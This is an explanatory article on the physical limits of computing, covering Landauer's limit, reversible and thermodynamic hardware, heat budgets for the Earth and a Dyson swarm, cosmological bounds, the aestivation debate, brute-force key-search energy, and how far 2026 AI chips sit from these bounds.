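
Resetting a 0 and resetting a 1 can each create k ln 2 of entropy, since ½ + ½ = 1. A machine that creates only 0.1k when it resets a 0 must create at least 2.35k when it resets a 1, so designers can't avoid the limit by reducing the entropy created in one case. Myrvold also argues that a slow enough process can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. The limit applies to the average across runs, which may differ widely.

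Myrvold and Norton disagree partly because Myrvold leaves out the equipment that applies the forces, while Norton's argument covers the whole apparatus. The experiments support Myrvold about the heat released by the bit itself, but they also leave out the equipment. The laser in the bead experiment supplied at least 15 milliwatts, or 0.15 joules in a ten-second erasure, which is more than 10^19 times the Landauer limit. One piece of equipment could drive many bits at once, so the energy it uses per bit might be small, but these experiments don't show how small.

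Some critics reject the limit altogether. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) calls the experimental proofs flawed and points to the problem of controlling the barrier. Bennett (2003) defends the limit in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, but finds most merit in the objection that it is not independent of the second law. That objection doesn't weaken the limit for computers, because a machine that beat the limit would break the second law. Norton's objection would only increase the energy needed for erasure, so kT ln 2 remains a safe lower bound for a complete erasure that leaves no trace.

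### Why real devices use more

A bit must withstand random thermal motion, which has a chance of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt of carrying it over a barrier of energy E. Suppose a chip has 10^10 switches, each with 10^9 chances a second to fail, and it should make fewer than one such error a year. That gives 3 × 10^26 chances a year, so the barrier must be at least 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10^-19 joules, which is 88 times the Landauer limit.

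A high barrier doesn't have to waste energy. The experimenters lowered and raised the bead's barrier gently, so a slow erasure released less than a tenth of the barrier's height as heat. Ordinary chips store a bit as charge on a wire or transistor and turn the stored energy into heat every time the bit changes, so the reliability they need determines how much energy each change uses.

Erasing a bit faster produces more heat. If the bead formula still held for an erasure lasting a millisecond, the heat would be over 8,000 kT. But the extra heat depends on how long the bead takes to drift between the traps. That time is proportional to the bead's width and to the square of the distance, so shrinking both a thousandfold would divide it by 10^9. A millisecond erasure would then produce almost no extra heat. At very high speeds, the memory also has no time to pass its heat to the surroundings.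 Barros and colleagues calculate that it then heats up, which raises the minimum from kT ln 2 to about kT, before counting the other heat that speed adds.

In practice, moving data often takes more energy than processing it. A millimetre of wire on a chip stores about 5 × 10^-14 joules when charged to 0.7 volts, 17 million times the Landauer limit, and a conventional circuit loses that energy each time it charges the wire. Fetching data from main memory takes even more energy because the data travels farther. In 2014 the engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that on chips from a few years earlier, fetching 64 bits from main memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4. No comparable physical minimum is known for moving a bit, because moving it doesn't erase it. The energy used by wires depends on engineering, and better designs could reduce it.

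### Computing without erasing

If erasing information is the only operation that must use a minimum amount of energy, a computer can avoid using that energy by keeping enough information to undo every step. The Toffoli gate, for example, acts on three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

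To find out whether four bits a, b, c and d are all 1, a reversible computer can use three blank bits:

1. It sets the first blank bit to the AND of a and b, and the second to the AND of c and d.
2. It sets the third to the AND of the first two. This is the answer.
3. It repeats the two gates from step 1, which returns the first two bits to 0.

This takes five gates instead of three, and leaves only the answer and the original inputs to erase. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that the same approach works for any computation. The computer saves a record of each step, copies the answer to blank memory, and then runs backwards to clear the record. Suppose a calculation takes 10^12 steps and has a 1,000-bit answer. If an ordinary computer erases one bit per step, it must release at least 2.9 × 10^-9 joules. A reversible computer that keeps its inputs has to release only 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, when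 someone deletes the answer.

The simplest version takes about twice as long as the ordinary computation and must record every step, which requires 125 gigabytes in this example. Bennett later found a way to use less memory. The computer divides the work into ten stages, saves its state after each, and then works backwards to clear every saved state except the last. Completing ten stages this way takes 19 runs, ten forwards and nine backwards. Each stage can be divided into ten in the same way.

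With six levels of division, there are a million short stages of a million steps each. The computer runs 19^6, or about 47 million, short stages instead of a million, so it takes 47 times as many steps. It needs to store at most 55 saved states and the record of one short stage, which takes up about 125 kilobytes. The method saves energy only if each reversible step loses less than 1/47 as much energy as an ordinary step. Bennett's method would waste energy on a conventional chip, because the chip would lose as much as before at every step and take more steps.

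Reversible hardware reduces the energy lost as heat in each step by changing voltages gradually. Connecting a wire of capacitance C suddenly to a supply of voltage V loses ½CV² as heat. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, much longer than the circuit's natural response time s, the loss is about CV² × s/t. With a response time of 10 picoseconds and a rise lasting 1 nanosecond, the loss is 2 percent of the sudden one. The circuit must also recover the stored energy when the voltage falls.

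Slower switching saves power even when the total work per second stays the same. If each circuit runs at a hundredth of the speed and loses a hundredth as much energy per step, a machine needs a hundred times as many circuits to do the same work, but it uses a hundredth of the power. Below some speed, however, the energy used per step rises again, because transistors leak current all the time and a slower step gives them longer to leak.

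### What prototypes have measured

Superconducting circuits have some of the lowest measured losses. In 2020 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described MANA, a small processor built from superconducting switches that lose about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per operation. This is below the Landauer limit at room temperature but 35 times the limit at 4.2 kelvin, where the switches operate. Real refrigerators use roughly 1,000 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, which brings the total to about 1.4 × 10^-18 joules per operation, nearly 500 times the room-temperature limit. MANA changes its bits gradually, but its logic is not fully reversible.

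Vaire Computing, which works with ordinary silicon, said in 2025 that its first test chip, Ice River, had recovered energy from its own circuits, cutting net energy use by less than a factor of two. Vaire's long-term target is a factor of 4,000, which no chip has demonstrated.

Thermodynamic computers use random thermal motion as part of the calculation. The voltage on a capacitor, for instance, fluctuates with a variance of kT/C, so measuring the variance gives the reciprocal of C. Several connected circuits can invert a matrix in the same way. The drawback is that precise results require many readings. Measuring a variance to within 1 percent takes about 20,000 independent readings, and matching one part in 65,536, the resolution of a 16-bit whole number, would take about 9 billion.

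Researchers at Normal Computing published results from a device of this kind in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Its eight connected circuits on a board generated random numbers with a chosen distribution and inverted small matrices. This shows that the principle works, but the device is too small to show whether a large machine would save energy. The company later announced a chip and claimed it could be up to 1,000 times more efficient on some tasks.

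Extropic, another company, modeled future hardware in 2025 and estimated that its design could generate simple images with about 1/10,000 of the energy a graphics processor uses. The company built and measured one component, a circuit that produces random bits using about 3.5 × 10^-16 joules each, or 120,000 times the Landauer limit. The limit applies to thermodynamic computers too, because they have to reset the memory that stores their readings.

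### Limits on bits learned per joule

Some researchers have tried to turn the Landauer limit into a limit on intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures. One is how many bits a machine learns about the structure of its surroundings per joule. The other is how many bits of control it has per joule, which reflects how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about.

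The maximum derived for learning is one bit per kT ln 2 of heat, or 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at 300 kelvin. This limit holds only if the machine reuses its memory and the calculation includes the heat released by clearing it. A machine supplied with blank memory can copy any number of bits into it by reversible steps, releasing arbitrarily little heat if it works slowly enough, because the energy for erasure was used earlier, when the memory was prepared. A similar figure has been suggested as a yardstick for control, but it hasn't been proved as a general limit.

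One example compares two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The larger model needs 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test text, which saves 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more than training the smaller model. This is about 0.1 bits saved per extra joule, which looks more than 10^21 times worse than the limit.

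That comparison is misleading because the billion tokens are an arbitrary choice. With a trillion tokens, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule. The saving would then be 4.5 × 10^11 bits, while a billion parameters of 16 bits each can store only 1.6 × 10^10 bits. The proved limit therefore applies only to bits stored in the machine, which are different from bits saved on a test text. Takahashi and Hayashi say that the figure depends on conventions and recommend it for comparing systems under the same rules, where it could be useful.

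The limit on stored bits is also very loose. Filling those 1.6 × 10^10 bits of parameters requires at least 4.6 × 10^-11 joules, while training the model took an estimated 7.3 × 10^9 joules. Most of the energy goes into finding good parameter values. The limit doesn't determine how much computation that search needs, so it can't show how much less energy training could use.

Another problem is that useless information counts as much as useful information. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) proposes counting only information that helps a system predict or control what matters to it. In his example, one learner stores the single bit that determines the right action, a second stores that bit and an irrelevant one, and a third stores only the irrelevant bit. By this measure, the first two have each learned one useful bit and the third has learned none. In tests across 1,000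 simulated environments, the first learner always succeeded, while the second succeeded 54 percent of the time.

Djordjevic bases his energy figures on assumed numbers of erasures, not measurements, and someone still has to decide what counts as useful. He points out that a trained machine that has stopped learning gains no new bits, so its efficiency score is zero however capable it is. A limit on bits per joule therefore sets a minimum on the energy a machine needs to acquire and retain information, but does not limit how intelligent it can become.

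## Totals for a planet, a star and the universe

Erasing a bit has a minimum energy cost, so the power available to a computer limits how many bits it can erase each second. Estimating the total for a planet or a star takes three steps:

1. Find the available power.
2. Multiply it by the fraction that reaches the computing hardware.
3. Divide by the energy of one operation.

A useful estimate gives both a physical bound and an engineering ceiling. The physical bound assumes that all the power reaches the hardware and that each operation erases one bit at the Landauer limit, 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. The engineering ceiling uses realistic power sources and logic gates. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) puts the heat from a modern gate at typically 10^5 times the Landauer limit. Wires and memory use more energy still, so a ceiling based on gates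 alone overstates what present technology can do. The results can be converted to FLOPs at about 1,000 bit operations per 32-bit FLOP, the figure used in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023).

### How much computing the Earth could cool

For a planet, the tightest limit is heat. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add human waste heat to the usual balance between sunlight and radiation:

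S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre), A is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects (about 0.3), Q is the waste heat per square metre, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. With no waste heat, the left side is 238 watts per square metre and T is 288 kelvin. One degree of warming raises T⁴ by 1.4 percent, which requires a Q of 3.3 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's whole surface, that is 1.7 × 10^15 watts.

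People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while greenhouse gases trap an extra 2.7 watts per square metre. By a simple formula, energy use could grow about 80-fold before its heat alone warmed the planet by a degree. The real limit is probably somewhat lower, because in one test the formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming where climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54.

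If computers used the whole 1.7 × 10^15 watts, the physical bound would be 6 × 10^35 bits erased per second. The engineering ceiling assumes that nuclear plants supply the power and turn a third of their heat into electricity. Modern gates could then do 2 × 10^30 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP/s. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) roughly estimates that all the world's computers do 10^21 FLOP/s on 10^11 watts, so this ceiling is about two million times higher. Extra power accounts for a factor of about 6,000, and the rest comes from assuming that whole computers are as efficient as their gates.

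Solar power adds less heat, but it doesn't remove the limit. Zhu and Zhu's first paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), calls solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that the Earth already receives. Balbi and Lingam point out that dark panels also absorb sunlight that the Earth would have reflected. By their formula, a panel that reflects 10 percent of the light and turns 20 percent into electricity adds about one joule of heat for each joule of electricity, compared with three for the nuclear plant. The panel adds less heat on ground that is already dark.

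### Forecasts of a heat limit

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if energy use grows by 15 percent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, in 67 years. Their result implies a starting temperature of 255 kelvin, which the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 kelvin, reaching the boiling point would take 62 years, and one degree of warming would take 30.

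The growth rate matters far more than the starting temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith apply a growth rate of 15 percent a year to all human energy use from the start, but that is the recent rate for AI's electricity use, which was 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. At 2.1 percent, the average for all energy since 1964, one degree of warming would take about 210 years. If AI alone grew at 15 percent from roughly 5 × 10^10 watts, the same warming would take about 70 years. These calculations assume that growth continues and are not evidence that it will.

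Zhu and Zhu's second paper gives a more alarming figure, a countdown of 6.5 years until global warming reaches 1.5 degrees, but it has almost no bearing on the limits of computing. They calculate that warming the upper ocean by the remaining 0.3 degrees would take 1.42 × 10^23 joules, and divide this by the 2.19 × 10^22 joules that the Earth gains each year. Nearly all of that gain is sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. Computers running on 10^11 watts release about one seven-thousandth as much heat.

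The heat that computers release won't warm the Earth enough to limit machines built soon. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), the world's demand for AI power could eventually approach a terawatt, or 10^12 watts. Heat from that much power would warm the Earth by less than a thousandth of a degree, by Balbi and Lingam's formula. Carbon dioxide from the power stations could warm it much more.

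Moving computers into orbit would keep most of their heat away from the Earth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's calculation that launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts a ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator at 300 kelvin sheds 459 watts per square metre from each face, so shedding a gigawatt takes about 1.1 square kilometres of panel with both faces exposed to cold space.

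Zhu and Zhu argue in their second paper that launching the satellites would take too much energy for this to help the Earth, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. A rocket that burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes releases about 5 × 10^11 joules for each tonne it delivers. A satellite running at 100 kilowatts per tonne would keep that much heat off the Earth in about two months, though making the rocket and satellite also takes energy.

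### The Sun's full output

The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation might surround its star with enough material to use all its light, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere. A solid shell would be unstable, so most later writers assume a swarm of satellites, each with a solar collector facing the star and a radiator facing away. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone* calculates that a swarm with 90 percent efficiency at 290 kelvin could erase about 10^47 bits a second, and converts this to 10^44 FLOP/s.

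The designer of a full swarm can't choose its temperature and size separately, because the swarm has to radiate away all the power it collects. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a swarm that radiates only outwards settles at 394 kelvin. To run at 300 kelvin, it would have to be about 1.7 times as far out. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives the greatest possible rate of erasure:

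rate = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

L is the star's output, T is the swarm's temperature, and T* is the star's surface temperature, about 5,770 kelvin for the Sun. The last bracket is the largest fraction of the light that any engine could turn into work. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away more entropy per joule than ordinary heat flow. For a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second.

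Colder swarms can erase more bits a second, but the gains are small for the material they need. A swarm 100 times as far from the star would have 10,000 times the area and run at 39 kelvin, but it would erase only 11 times as many bits. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) puts the maximum, for a vast swarm almost as cold as space itself, at 10^49 bits a second.

Some writers have proposed nesting several swarms, so that each outer one runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that this gains little or nothing. The total number of erasures depends on how much entropy leaves the outermost layer, and a single layer at the same distance could produce as much entropy.

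Wright's formula assumes that the swarm catches all the light, that no heat returns to the star, and that the devices converting light into work are ideal. The most obvious obstacle is the amount of material. A layer one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would need roughly the mass of the Earth, and a full swarm needs several layers because satellites on crossing orbits would block one another's light. People have put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit around the Earth, and a single layer around the Sun would cover about 3 × 10^18 times that area. At Musk's rate of 100 gigawatts a year, reaching the Sun's full output would take about 4 × 10^15 years.

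The table compares the Earth with the Sun. The physical bound is calculated at 300 kelvin without Wright's refinements, and the engineering ceiling for the Sun is based on solar panels that are 20 percent efficient.

| Power source | Watts | Physical bound, bits erased per second | Physical bound, FLOP/s | Engineering ceiling, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, with one degree of warming | 1.7 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^27 |
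| The Sun's full output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^38 |

### What the universe could have computed

For the universe, only a physical bound makes sense, since nobody has a design to base an engineering ceiling on. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), applied the formula behind his ultimate laptop to all the matter within reach of light since the Big Bang:

1. The matter has a density ρ of about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, so each cubic metre contains ρc² joules.
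2. In t seconds, light crosses a region with a volume of roughly c³t³.
3. Dividing the region's energy by ħ gives its greatest number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total, ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

For an age of 10^10 years, the total is about 10^120 operations. Lloyd deliberately leaves out factors such as 2π. He gives a second formula, the square of the ratio of the universe's age to the Planck time (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds). For the same age, the two formulas give 2 × 10^119 and 3 × 10^121, so the estimate is good only to within an order of magnitude or two.

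Lloyd also estimates that the universe could hold 10^90 bits if all its matter became radiation, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too. For comparison, he estimates that all the world's computers had done at most 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote.

Jordan's objection to the laptop figure applies to the total of 10^120 operations too. The total also counts every particle's ordinary motion as computing, so it describes the operations matter could have performed rather than computing anyone could have used.

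### What the future universe allows

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated how much energy anyone could ever collect in the future. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for any signal from them to reach us. Krauss and Starkman imagine self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation, and beam it home. The machines could send radiation back from only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The total is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

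Theory predicts that the horizon gives off faint radiation at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. No computer can stay colder than this without using energy for refrigeration. Dividing the total energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Computing at the distant sites and sending back only the results gives about a sixth as many, because each site has limited time before it loses contact.

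The 600-year limit on growth that Markov cites comes from the total of 1.35 × 10^120 bits. At 18 months per doubling, 600 years is 400 doublings, and 2^400 is about 2.6 × 10^120, so the calculation seems to start from a single bit. Starting from Lloyd's 10^31 operations instead gives about 440 years. In either case, growth would reach other limits much sooner.

The limit assumes that the acceleration continues unchanged and that processing each bit uses the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. Reversible computing could use less energy, but it couldn't avoid the limit on storage. Krauss and Starkman get the same number when they calculate how many bits the collected energy could register.

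### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

In 1979 Dyson proposed a way for thought to continue forever on a finite store of energy. The thinking machine would alternate between bursts of activity and longer and longer periods of hibernation, using half its remaining energy in each burst. During hibernation, it would radiate its heat away while the universe cooled.

Suppose the temperature also halves between bursts. Each burst then has half as much energy as the one before, but erasing a bit takes half as much energy too, so every burst allows the same number of erasures. Infinitely many bursts therefore allow infinitely many erasures, without using more than the machine's original store of energy.

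This works only if the temperature keeps falling towards zero. Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and the horizon's radiation keeps the temperature above a fixed minimum. Starting from today's 2.7 kelvin, the temperature can halve only about 100 times before reaching that minimum. After that, each burst allows half as many erasures as the last, and all the remaining bursts together add no more than one early burst, so the total is about 100 bursts' worth of erasures instead of infinite.

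Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that no finite physical system could perform infinitely many computations on finite energy, even if it erased almost nothing. They accept that the mathematics allows this under certain assumptions about how the system sheds heat. Even if a machine could do it, finite memory would eventually force it to repeat earlier computations.

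### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that even with a temperature floor, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible has a strong reason to save its energy and wait. The universe will reach its floor in about 1.4 × 10^12 years, and erasing a bit will then take about 10^30 times less energy than it does now. They suggest this may be why we see no signs of aliens, who could be aestivating (sleeping through a hot season).

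They argue that reversible computing doesn't remove the incentive to wait, because even a reversible machine has to correct errors, which means erasing bits. But by their own account a factor of 10^30 is optimistic, because a computer's own heat keeps it above the background temperature. A machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies, running on a single watt, would settle at 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvin. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, quantum effects also cause more errors than heat does. Their more realistic machine stops cooling at that temperature and erases 10^93 bits over 5.7 × 10^44 years. At 3 kelvin the same energy would erase about 6 × 10^84 bits, so waiting increases the total by a factor of a few hundred million.

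Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument misidentifies the scarce resource. A computer uses up negentropy when it erases bits. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. Erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the background temperature.

Suppose a computer has two metal blocks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 200, and each takes one joule to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running between them can power bit erasures and return the resulting heat to the colder block until both blocks reach 300 kelvin. The blocks' total entropy rises by 0.118 joules per kelvin, enough for 1.2 × 10^22 erasures. None of the heat goes into space, so the number of erasures doesn't depend on the temperature of space, and waiting for space to cool would not increase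 it.

The universe is full of such differences, such as hot stars near cold planets. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference in that matter. Until then, it has more reason to hurry than to wait, because stars are constantly wasting negentropy.

The reply is convincing about the thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarises the original argument fairly. Temperature still matters in some cases. A computer that dumps its heat into space today, as a solar swarm would, loses the chance to use a colder background later. For energy already spread evenly through all accessible matter, waiting multiplies the number of erasures. Bennett and colleagues warn that their simple model leaves out features of the expanding universe that might change both arguments.

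### One search at every scale

Trying every possible encryption key is a good test of these totals because the number of steps is known exactly. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. Erasing one bit per key at 300 kelvin requires 9.8 × 10^17 joules. A 256-bit key has 1.2 × 10^77 possible values, and erasing one bit for each at the same temperature would require 3.3 × 10^56 joules.

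| Energy supply | All 128-bit keys | All 256-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 13 hours | 5 × 10^35 years |
| Earth, with one degree of warming | 10 minutes | 6 × 10^33 years |
| The Sun's full output | 2.6 nanoseconds | 2.8 × 10^22 years |
| All the energy anyone could ever collect | 3 × 10^-50 of the supply | 10^-11 of the supply |

The thirteen-hour figure is a lower bound on the energy, so it does not show that 128-bit keys are weak. Testing one key takes roughly 30,000 gate operations in a common cipher, and a modern gate uses 10^5 times the Landauer limit per operation. With both factors included, a 128-bit search would use as much energy as humanity does in about 5 million years. The Sun's full output would supply that much energy in about 8 seconds.

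The limit for 256-bit keys is conditional, although people often cite it as proof that no computer could ever search them all. At the minimum temperature of the far-future universe, erasing one bit for each of the 2^256 keys would take only 3 × 10^24 joules, which the Sun gives out in 8 milliseconds. The calculation also assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved for any cipher in common use.

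Reversible computing changes the result most. A reversible machine could test a key, undo the test, add one to the key and continue, without erasing anything until it found the answer. Deleting the 256-bit answer afterwards would take at least 7 × 10^-19 joules, and the rest of the search would need no minimum amount of energy. In practice, the machine would have to correct errors, which erases bits. To finish on one year of the Sun's output at 300 kelvin, it could erase no more than one bit for every 2.8 × 10^22 keys it tried. At 30,000 gate operations per key, that means less than one error in about 10^27 operations.

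Even a machine that tested 10^30 keys a second would need about 4 × 10^39 years to try them all. Grover's algorithm would shorten the search, but time would still be a harder limit than energy.

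## Measuring the gap between today's chips and the bounds

An AI chip that entered production in 2026 is about 2.5 orders of magnitude short of the maximum efficiency that one careful estimate gives for silicon. It is 5.6 orders of magnitude short of the Landauer limit and 32 short of the Margolus–Levitin bound on speed. These figures depend on choices that many published estimates don't state. Electricity, chip supply, money and the time data take to travel between chips will probably restrict large AI systems long before any of these limits do.

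### Working out the gap for one chip

Rubin is the main processor in the AI computers that NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, began producing in volume in 2026. The calculation uses NVIDIA's published specifications:

1. Take the chip's speed at a stated precision. Rubin does 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. This is the "dense" rating. "Sparse" ratings are higher because they count multiplications by zero that the chip skips.
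2. Find the power of the whole system. A 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, so each one accounts for 2,500 watts, including its share of networking and cooling.
3. Correct for utilisation, the fraction of the rated speed that real work achieves. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov quotes Meta's figure for training one of its largest models, which works out at about 20 percent. At that rate, Rubin does 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
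4. Divide the power by the speed. Each FLOP takes 3.1 × 10^-12 joules.
5. Convert to bit operations. At about 600 logic-gate operations per 16-bit FLOP, each gate operation takes 5.2 × 10^-15 joules.
6. Divide by the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin, 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. The gap is a factor of 1.8 million, or 6.3 orders of magnitude.

At the full rated speed, the gap would be 5.6 orders of magnitude, so low utilisation accounts for another 0.7. The power figure is less certain. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weak source, puts the chip's own power at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which leaves little of the 2,500 watts for everything else. Even if the true total were 50 percent higher, though, the gap would grow by only 0.2 orders of magnitude.

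The conversion in step 5 matters far more:

| Bit operations per 16-bit FLOP | What they count | Gap to the Landauer limit, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole FLOP, treated as one bit flip | 9.0 |
| 16 | The fewest bits lost when a 16-bit result replaces two random 16-bit inputs | 7.8 |
| 600 | Gate operations in schoolbook multiplication | 6.3 |
| 15,000 | Transistor switches in a real chip | 4.9 |

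The last row comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which analyzes the H100, a chip NVIDIA released in 2022. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and does about 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s, or 148,000 transistors per FLOP. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any cycle.

Treating a FLOP as one bit flip is a mistake, but each of the other conversions is reasonable for a different comparison. A factor of 16 gives the gap for a hypothetical multiplier that erases as little as possible, 600 compares today's gates with ideal ones, and 15,000 gives the energy used each time a transistor switches, including in its wires. An estimate of the gap that omits its conversion factor could be off by four orders of magnitude.

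### Three limits side by side

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional silicon chips could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule with 4-bit numbers. Rubin is rated at 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s at that precision, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOPs per joule for the whole system. The estimated limit is about 340 times higher.

| Limit | What it restricts | Gap at rated speed | Gap at 20 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
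| Silicon ceiling | Energy per FLOP in conventional chips | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Landauer limit, 600 gates per FLOP | Heat per bit erased | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Margolus–Levitin bound, one kilogram | Operations per second | 32.4 | 33.1 |

The first two limits can be compared directly. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 64 gates, so at the silicon ceiling each gate operation would use about 1,200 times the Landauer limit. Better silicon chips could close about 2.5 of the 5.6 orders of magnitude between today's chips and the Landauer limit, but closing the other 3.1 would take a different kind of device.

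The table's Margolus–Levitin bound is based on an assumed mass of one kilogram for a Rubin chip. If the chip and its share of the equipment weighed ten kilograms, the gap would grow by one order of magnitude. Most of this gap comes from counting the energy equivalent of the chip's mass. A gate operation at the rated speed uses about 10^-15 joules, which would allow about 6 × 10^18 changes a second. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 × 10^9 times a second, so the gap calculated this way is only about 9.5 orders of magnitude.

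### How Ho and colleagues built the silicon ceiling

The estimate covers CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all computers. Ho and colleagues added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them, and gave each quantity a range:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP, each charging one wire | 30 | 3,000 |
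| Length of each wire | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The low number of switches comes from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, that makes 30 switches. The high number allows ten times as many transistors for control circuits and assumes that they all switch. The high capacitance is today's value, which has barely changed in 15 years. In theory, transistors could work at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues think that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the savings.

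Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate. The transistors use 300 × 1.7 × 10^-19, or 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP. Each wire uses energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so 300 wires use 5.5 × 10^-17 joules. Together, these allow about 9 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times. Their average efficiency is about half as high because one unfavourable value can dominate the total energy.

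The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the ranges are right, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true ceiling is within a factor of five of the estimate, between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16. The ranges are partly judgement. The paper misstates the Landauer limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT rather than kT ln 2. The error makes little difference because the range for one switch covers a factor of 33.

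The estimate understates the energy used by memory, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues put the present-day energy of fetching one bit from main memory at about 5 × 10^-12 joules. Fetching a 4-bit number then takes 2 × 10^-11 joules, nearly 100,000 times the energy of a FLOP at the ceiling. Unless fetching comes to use much less energy, a chip would have to use each number about 100,000 times before arithmetic made up half of its energy use.

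The ceiling also applies to only one technology. It does not cover reversible circuits, optical connections or chips that compute inside their memory. Any of these might exceed it, although none has yet done so in a large general-purpose processor.

### How much of this headroom newer chips have used

Ho and colleagues calculated that the ceiling was 207 times the H100's efficiency. To compare different precisions, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit FLOP takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The table applies the same rule to Rubin and, as they did, counts only the chip's own power. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so its 4-bit row uses its 8-bit speed.

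| Precision | H100, FLOPs per joule | Rubin, FLOPs per joule | H100's headroom | Rubin's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 210 times | 130–170 times |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 | 420 times | 120–150 times |
| 4-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | 1,700 times | 240–310 times |

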